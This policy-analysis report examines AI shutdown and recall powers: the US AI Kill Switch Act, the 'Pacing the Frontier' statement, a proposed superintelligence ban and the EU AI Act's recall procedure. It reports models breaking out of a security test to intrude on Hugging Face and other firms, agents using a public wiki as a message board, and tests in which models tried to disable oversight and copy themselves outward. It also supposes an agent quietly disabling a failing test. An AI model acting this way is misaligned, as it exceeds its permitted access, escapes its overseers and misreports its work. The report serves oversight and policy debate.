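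Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, contained it and told law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own testing. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Sanders was campaigning for a ban at the time, but Nolan also reports that Hugging Face found out first. OpenAI was able to switch the model off, but for days nobody there knew there was a reason to. The company later deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it.

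Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also hacked other companies during security tests, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

### What the federal kill switch bill would do

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), they justified the bill by citing the recent break-in and the danger of Anthropic's models, which the Commerce Department had "to awkwardly use an export law to shut down". The break-in explains when the bill was introduced better than it explains what the bill says, because the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before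 OpenAI said its models were responsible.

The bill covers an AI system if it cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, the company offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test would exclude a model launched in June 2026 for the rest of that year, because it earned nothing in 2025. A large developer might still qualify through an older model, and officials would have to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that. But the wording matters because companies now replace their flagship models within months.

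A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from answering, cut off some or all users, and shut the model down. It would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of one. Each of these counts as a covered incident:

- The model or someone else sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
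- The model hides an ability, intention or action from a system meant to monitor it or shut it down.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after finding that a covered incident had occurred. The Secretary would act through the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident and could range from suspending a few accounts to a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and the records of what the model did. A company that defied the order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

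Under the bill, an order could last indefinitely without renewal. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the court would have no deadline for ruling. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, also with no deadline, and would not have to publish the reasons.

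### Whether the bill fits the events behind it

The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face break-in began inside a structured test, and one of the two models was not on sale, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the models left the closed environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. That reading is plausible, but the government shouldn't have to win this argument before using an emergency law. The exclusion is reasonable because researchers need to provoke bad behaviour to study it. Congress could keep the exclusion for tests that stay contained and drop it once a model affects anyone outside.

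Even without the exclusion, an order would have come too late, because Hugging Face had contained the intrusion by the time anyone knew whose models were behind it. If a developer took two weeks to notice such an incident and used its full 15 days to report it, the government might not hear about it from the company for a month. Better monitoring of tests and a much shorter reporting deadline would have helped more than a shutdown order.

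The bill doesn't fit the June order any better. The Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to do something its filters were meant to prevent. A person misusing a model is different from a model pursuing its own unintended goal, and nobody claimed that the bypass had killed anyone or done $100 million of damage, so Homeland Security would probably have had no covered incident to act on.

For other cases, the definition is very broad, since only the second item on the list requires any harm. An AI agent asked to repair some code might quietly disable a test that the code keeps failing. The agent would arguably have pursued a goal that nobody intended, so officials could call this a loss of control. The proportionality requirement should prevent a shutdown over something this small, but a court would have to enforce it after the model was already offline.

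Lieu said in August that the bill, as written, would also not affect open-weight models. If a model had copied its weights to computers its developer does not control, Homeland Security could order the developer to shut down the original but not the copy.

### Who supports the bill, and where it stands

The groups that endorsed the bill on its first day all work on AI policy or safety. They include Americans for Responsible Innovation, the AI Policy Network, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI. Brendan Steinhauser, the Alliance's chief executive, said that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models, and wanted Congress to act "before a crisis forces the question". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, pointed to controlled tests in which models had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves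 to outside servers. These tests are relevant, but they may encourage such behaviour more than ordinary use does.

Lieu's office also cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute, in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut models down. The result, as Lieu's office reported it, does not address the harder question of who may use that ability.

TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warned that a government-ordered shutdown of an AI system could also disrupt companies that use it. The bill would partly address this by requiring officials to consider both the risk to critical infrastructure and gradual steps, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version.

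Republican leaders mostly opposed federal AI rules. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson saying companies could "self-regulate" and should slow down if they wanted to. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

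On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single senator can block such a request, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, did. In Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), Paul said that Congress should first hear from people in the industry and debate the rules, and that it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry on the floor in one day. Kennedy said his fellow Republicans had no appetite for doing anything.

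The House bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends, and House Democrats have since elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post in the House. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. But Giella (2026) recalls in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if the Republicans lost. If he vetoed the bill, it would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to become law.

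### "Pacing the Frontier"

A shutdown power works on models that a company already offers to customers. Many people inside the companies worry more about the earlier stage, as AI takes over the research that produces the next AI. In "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement published on 28 July, they wrote that this could speed up progress until nobody understood or controlled the resulting systems, and that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

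Such tools might let one company or country check that another has slowed down. Some experts suggested to Nolan an agreement like those on nuclear weapons, with limits on each side and ways to verify them. The signatories did not specify any tools, what should trigger a slowdown, who would decide on it or how long it would last. They did not ask anyone to slow down now, and they made no request about releasing or withdrawing models.

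The omissions made the statement easy to sign. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. By the time Zvi Mowshowitz published *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the total was 1,224, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the request.

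These are large numbers for an industry whose companies compete so hard, but they are a small share of the workforce. Mowshowitz reproduces a count made on the evening of 28 July, with staff totals taken from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind and other Google staff | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

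The shares are rough estimates because LinkedIn totals include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers. About half of the signatures in this count came from Anthropic, and hardly anyone from Elon Musk's AI company seems to have signed.

The signatories differed on whether a slowdown would be needed. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who had criticised informal licensing in June, signed as an employee of OpenAI. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. The statement is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but it does little to show that they would agree on when to use it.

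### How critics read the signatories' motives

Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, says some critics dismissed it as a way to protect profits. The criticism has some merit, since a leading company loses least if everyone slows down together, and rules that are expensive to follow may keep out smaller rivals. Government backing would also help with antitrust law. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the statement, acknowledged that coordinating a slowdown raises antitrust problems.

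The profit motive is a weaker explanation for the individual researchers, who were asking for a way to limit their own work. It also fits poorly with the statement's timing, a week after OpenAI admitted an embarrassing failure. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, which also backs the kill switch bill, thought the statement read almost like "a call for help". But the statement did not commit the companies to anything, so a better test of their motives would be whether they accept a specific limit with outside inspectors.

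Other critics saw the statement as a step towards international tyranny. This worry has some basis, because verifying a slowdown everywhere would require wide access to data centres and company records. However, it applies to the design of a future agreement, and the statement did not propose a design.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, criticised the signatories for saying too little. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and the engineers would not begin a joint statement by praising how much the bridge could improve people's commutes. Soares also pointed out that "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or the end of humanity, so readers and signatories might understand it differently.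 Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous and thought this was necessary to get so many signatures.

Speaker Johnson answered in September that companies may slow down if they want to, but this misses the signatories' main point. A company that stops alone loses customers and staff to those that continue, so every company may prefer a general slowdown and still refuse to go first. To get around this, Wiener and the lawmakers who wrote the New York and Illinois safety laws asked the companies that same month to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves immediately, with independent checks, while governments caught up. Neither their request nor the signatories' had produced a federal programme by mid-September, when Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax".

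### Calls to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 Hinton, Bengio and many others had gone much further, calling "for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The ban would end only when scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a proposed halt to building AI data centres, quotes the call and names both men. This is direct evidence that the scientists' words reached people drafting laws, though the drafters may have quoted them only to support a plan they already had.

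Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas turned the idea into a bill in September 2026. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

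The proposals would affect customers and developers in very different ways:

| Proposal | New models | Models already in use |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies could release them without approval but must be able to switch them off | Homeland Security could slow them or shut them down after a covered incident |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | They might arrive later, if governments built the tools and agreed to use them | No effect |
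| October 2025 statement | Nobody could develop superintelligence until the two conditions were met | No effect on models that fall short of superintelligence |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Development would pause, and later models would need federal approval | The agency would oversee the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence |

The threshold in the last row is hard to define. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone can easily modify to do so. A second definition covers systems that could plan and carry out the overthrow of the government. Many models on sale in 2026 arguably already match people across a broad range of written tasks. If that meets the definition, the agency would have to destroy products that millions of people use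 every day. The sponsors may have meant something far more capable, but a law that carries prison sentences would need a clearer definition.

Some current employees of AI companies also endorsed the bill, Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in catastrophe for humanity. Employees who support a ban are speaking against their own financial interest, so their sincerity is easier to accept than that of a company endorsing a vague request, though this doesn't make their forecasts more accurate. Cappelletti describes the bill as unlikely to pass.

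### The case for having the power before an emergency

A developer needs time to prepare to shut a model down. It has to know where every copy of the model is running, which customers depend on it and what they can use instead. If the developer learns this only during a crisis, the shutdown will be slower and do more damage. This part of the kill switch bill is the easiest to defend, because the developer benefits from the preparation even if no official ever orders a shutdown.

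Legal authority also helps when a company disagrees with the government. In June Anthropic complied within hours, although the legal theory behind the order was doubtful. Another company might have gone to court and kept its model running. Export law is also poorly suited to a danger that doesn't involve foreigners, such as a model that damages its American owner's systems.

Sanders and Casar add that voluntary promises are not enough, pointing out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all promised to halt or delay their work if safety fell behind. Nolan reports that several outside safety experts thought the Hugging Face incident might have crossed the "critical" level at which OpenAI had pledged to pause until it had better controls. In September OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach that level for hacking. OpenAI may have been right that its controls were good enough by then,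 but no law required it to get anyone else's agreement.

### Misuse, error and the single switch

The president can dismiss the Secretary of Homeland Security and may have friends and enemies among the AI companies, so the power to restrict AI could be misused for political ends. The kill switch bill limits this danger by requiring a covered incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress. But once a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary could order a company to suspend any account that the Secretary believes poses a risk of breaking the law or merely the model's terms of service. An official could use this against a newspaper or a campaign group without affecting anyone else's access. The proportionality requirement might stop this, but Congress could remove the temptation by limiting such orders to accounts involved in the incident.

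Honest mistakes would be common even under a fair-minded Secretary. A shutdown makes sense when

chance that the danger is real × damage prevented > cost of the shutdown

If a hypothetical shutdown would cost customers $1 billion and could prevent $20 billion of damage, officials should order it when the chance of that damage is above 5 percent. About 19 in 20 orders issued near that threshold would turn out to have been unnecessary. Most uses of a sensible emergency power will therefore look mistaken, and outsiders will find it hard to tell caution from abuse.

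This is a strong reason for orders to expire. Suppose the $1 billion is the cost of a ten-day shutdown, or $100 million a day. If tests in the first three days cut the chance of real danger from 5 percent to 1 percent, the expected benefit of staying offline falls to $200 million, which would justify only two more days. The kill switch bill would not require anyone to redo this calculation after the first order.

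A single switch also creates a danger. Giella links the renewed interest in kill switches partly to a run of outages that affected email, air travel and banking. Switching off an established model could cause similar failures, as Alex Stamos warned in June. An intruder who gained control of the switch could cause them deliberately, and a frightened employee could cause them by obeying a forged order. Spreading work across several models and testing the fallback to an earlier version in advance would each reduce the damage. The bill would require officials to consider fallbacks when they write the rules, but would not require companies to have one.

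### What the June order adds to the argument

Opponents of new powers can fairly point to the two events that Lieu and Moran cited, because neither shows that the government lacked the power to act. In June officials took two models offline within hours, and in July a shutdown order would have come after the damage.

But the June order also shows that the lack of a shutdown law does not restrain the government. Officials used another law, kept their evidence secret and gave Anthropic no established way to contest the decision. Under the bill's timetable, Anthropic could have asked for reconsideration by 14 June and would have had an answer by 19 June at the latest, with silence counting as a refusal. That was 11 days before Commerce lifted the controls. Anthropic could also have gone straight to an appeals court with a clear statute to argue about. This is a modest improvement, and it supports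 a statute more as a limit on officials than as a new power for them.

The bill as written would provide only part of that limit. It doesn't change the export powers, so an administration that couldn't show a covered incident could still send another letter like the one of 12 June. To restrain the government, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to shut down a model on safety grounds, or apply the same right of appeal to export orders. It could also make each order lapse after a week or two unless officials gave a court their evidence, in private if necessary. Under those terms, the government could still shut down a model immediately in a real emergency.

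## The European Union's recall power and the formal role of its scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, includes a procedure for taking a dangerous AI model off the market. American lawmakers were still debating such a procedure at the end of 2026. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand documents from AI companies, test their models, require repairs and, in extreme cases, have a model withdrawn or recalled. A panel of 60 outside scientists can start this procedure with a formal alert. By December, the Commission had used its power to demand information and had talked publicly about recalls, but there was no known recall.

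The Act's strictest rules for developers cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models so capable that they could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. That threshold is a tenth of the one in California's vetoed SB 1047. Developers must assess and reduce the risks of these models and report serious incidents without undue delay. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises the developers.

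### Who sits on the panel, and what an alert does

The European Commission recruited the panel's members through an open call, for renewable terms of 24 months. The Commission says it chose at most three people of any one nationality and looked for expertise in subjects such as model testing, cyberattacks and the measurement of computing power. Most members work at universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Yoshua Bengio is a member.

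The Act requires members to be independent of every company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. They serve in a personal capacity and sign declarations of confidentiality and commitment, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. Some ties remain, because people who know frontier models well have often worked with the companies. Miles Brundage used to work at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Another member, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, is also the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The AI Office receives the panel's alerts, so his role there may make the panel slightly less independent of the Commission.

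Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. At least a simple majority of members must vote for it, under the rule reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). With 60 members, that means 31 votes however many members take part, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against.

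An alert allows the Commission to act but does not oblige it to. Article 90 does not require anyone to publish the alert, and panel members have promised confidentiality, so if officials ignored an alert, outsiders might never learn of it. Panel members have more direct access to the Commission than the people who signed the June letter, but the signatories could make their views public immediately.

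### One model from alert to fine

Suppose an American company hosts a model called Vega, which qualifies as having systemic risk. A university laboratory finds that Vega can write working attacks on the software that controls power grids. The Commission could then proceed like this:

1. At least 31 panel members vote to alert the AI Office. The company has no right to comment at this stage.
2. The AI Office informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. Under Article 91, the Commission asks the company for Vega's test results and safety records, giving its purpose and a deadline. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work.
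3. After consulting the Board, the AI Office tests Vega under Article 92 or has independent experts do it, possibly panel members. The company can object in writing if it thinks a tester lacks independence.
4. If the tests raise "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, for instance with a better filter. Article 93 also lets it require the company to restrict Vega's supply, withdraw it or recall it. If the company offers good enough commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.
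5. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply.

The testers can get extensive access. The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), mention weights, source code and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of the testers' activity. When it chooses testers, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, which could rule out some of the most experienced people.

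The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before the second, third and fourth steps. Article 94 offers firmer protection by giving AI companies the same procedural rights as makers of other products under a 2019 regulation. The recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* describes this as a safeguard. Under the 2019 regulation, authorities must state the exact grounds for a decision and give the company at least ten working days to be heard first. If the matter is too urgent for that, they must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the decision.

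Before the Commission fines a company, the company has at least 21 days to respond in up to 50 pages, and it can ask to see the Commission's file. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the Court of Justice of the European Union can review every Commission decision under the Act. The Court can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" that a company recall a model, but it cannot withdraw the model itself. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum is lower than under the EU's data protection law (4 percent) or its law on online platforms (6 percent). It is still large enough that most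 companies would probably comply.

A withdrawal under the Act would apply only to the EU market. That should be easier to carry out than the June 2026 order, because a company can sort customers by country much more easily than by nationality. But if Vega were an open-weight model, copies already downloaded would keep working.

### The first four months

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on the date set in the original Act. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which kept that date but postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to August 2028.

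The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received one, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Some questions dealt with safety and security, others with copyright and transparency. Most went to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the office.

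On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that some of its agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but did not say when. The date matters because, according to a press report that Cornelißen cites, OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told the companies to sort out their own problems and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

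The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which companies had lost control of models. Five days later Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concerned the break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to the Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

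Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act regulates models on the EU market, and one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype. The panel met before Virkkunen's announcement, but it didn't necessarily prompt the requests, which may have gone out before the meeting.

### The code of practice and the letters about delay

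Outside experts had more direct influence on the rules that developers follow. The Act sets out duties in general terms, and a code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet them. The Commission asked independent academics and other specialists to lead the drafting, and nearly a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups could comment on the drafts. Bengio led the group on technical ways to reduce risk and Matthias Samwald led the one on assessing risk, while Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard were vice-chairs of other groups. All four now sit on the scientific panel. They know the code unusually well but may be slow to notice a danger that it overlooks.

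Companies can choose whether to sign the document the experts wrote. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed, while Meta had not as of May 2026. Christoph reports that the Commission promises signatories more trust and tells other companies to expect more requests for information.

A week before publication, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, wrote to the Commission asking for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were holding back European companies, and wanted time to simplify the rules. Civil society groups, including European Digital Rights, wrote that weakening the Act would leave people less protected. The companies had an obvious interest in a pause. Mistral itself would have been subject to the rules for general-purpose models, though it later signed the code.

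The companies got part of what they wanted. The Commission kept its timetable for general-purpose models, but that November it proposed delaying the high-risk rules, tying the delay to technical standards that were not ready. The companies had complained about this kind of uncertainty, but their letter may have made little difference, since officials could see for themselves that the standards were late.

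### How Europeans read the June order

The AI Act lets the Commission remove a model from Europe but not keep one available there. The June order made this obvious, because Europeans lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through a decision in Washington. Two EU officials responded without denying that the models might be dangerous. Regnier said two days after the order that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and said the episode underlined the need for technological sovereignty (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026).

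The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that several researchers called the order a wake-up call but disagreed about how to respond. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models, and Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment" of joint investment. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5 and preferred to secure access through contracts, backed by data centre investments and the threat of trade measures. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen said Europe lacks the large data centres and electricity for a serious attempt to build its own models. Researchers who call for investment in European AI may benefit from it, though Röttger and Geiping both argued against assuming that Europe could easily build competitive models.

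In *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, Shamir (2026), an analyst at RAND Europe, expected Washington to restore access soon, which it did. Shamir thought other models were good enough for most European work in the meantime, with cyberdefence the main exception. The EU had already waited about two months longer than the first American organisations for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. One member of the European Parliament, Aura Salla, thought Europe was better off without such models because of the security risks. Shamir replied that defenders need them to find flaws before attackers do.

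He also suggested that Europe gain leverage by hosting the data centres that American companies need. This might make Washington more reluctant to impose another order, but it would not protect Europeans from one. The Commerce Department's letter bound Anthropic as an American company, so Anthropic would have had to switch off the models wherever the servers were.

### Whether the procedure is too slow for a cyber emergency

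A model that can break into power grids could do damage while the Commission is still collecting documents. If, in the case of Vega, the panel needs one week to vote, the company two weeks to answer questions and the testers three weeks to finish, the Commission would decide after eight weeks, including ten working days for the hearing. OpenAI began to replace GPT-5.6 after it had been on general sale for exactly eight weeks.

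The office is also small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts its evaluation unit at 36 people, while *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) gives 38. Christoph cites a report that recommended at least 160 people by 2030.

But the Commission does not have to go through every step. The AI Office can test a model without an alert, and Article 93 does not expressly require a test before a recall. The procedural rules, in force since 10 August, also let the Commission take interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage. For these measures, it needs only initial evidence that the company has broken the Act.

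That last condition is a weakness, because a company may have followed every rule and still discover that its model is dangerous. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon bypass is right, the Commission would have struggled to show that Anthropic had broken any rule. The Commission would have had to use Article 93 and rely on the exception for urgent cases. A company could also argue in court that the Commission gave itself the power to order interim measures, because Articles 92, 93 and 101 don't mention that power.

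The American order was faster than anything the Commission has tried, but it had few of the same protections:

| | US order of June 2026 | Ordinary EU procedure | EU interim measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours | Probably weeks or months | Possibly days |
| Stated reasons | The letter gave no details of the danger | The Commission must state its exact grounds | The Commission must point to an apparent breach of the Act |
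| Expert input | No duty to consult outsiders | The panel can start the procedure, and its members can run the tests | No duty to consult the panel |
| Appeal | No established procedure for Anthropic | A hearing, then the Court of Justice | Probably a hearing afterwards, then the Court of Justice |

If the Commission had notified Anthropic on 12 June under the ordinary procedure, the ten working days would have ended on 26 June, the day the Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return for some users. Anthropic's evidence suggests that the wait would have done little harm. But it could have done great harm if attackers had gained the full hacking abilities of Mythos, and officials could not have been sure in advance whether they had.

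The European Commission would probably start by talking to the company, since it describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice and holds its formal powers in reserve. This may be the best way to act quickly, because a company that hosts its model can add a filter or suspend accounts the same day. But it has the same drawback as the informal American review before release, because if the company quietly complies, there is no decision for a court to review.

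A quick procedure also only helps if officials know that something has gone wrong. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.
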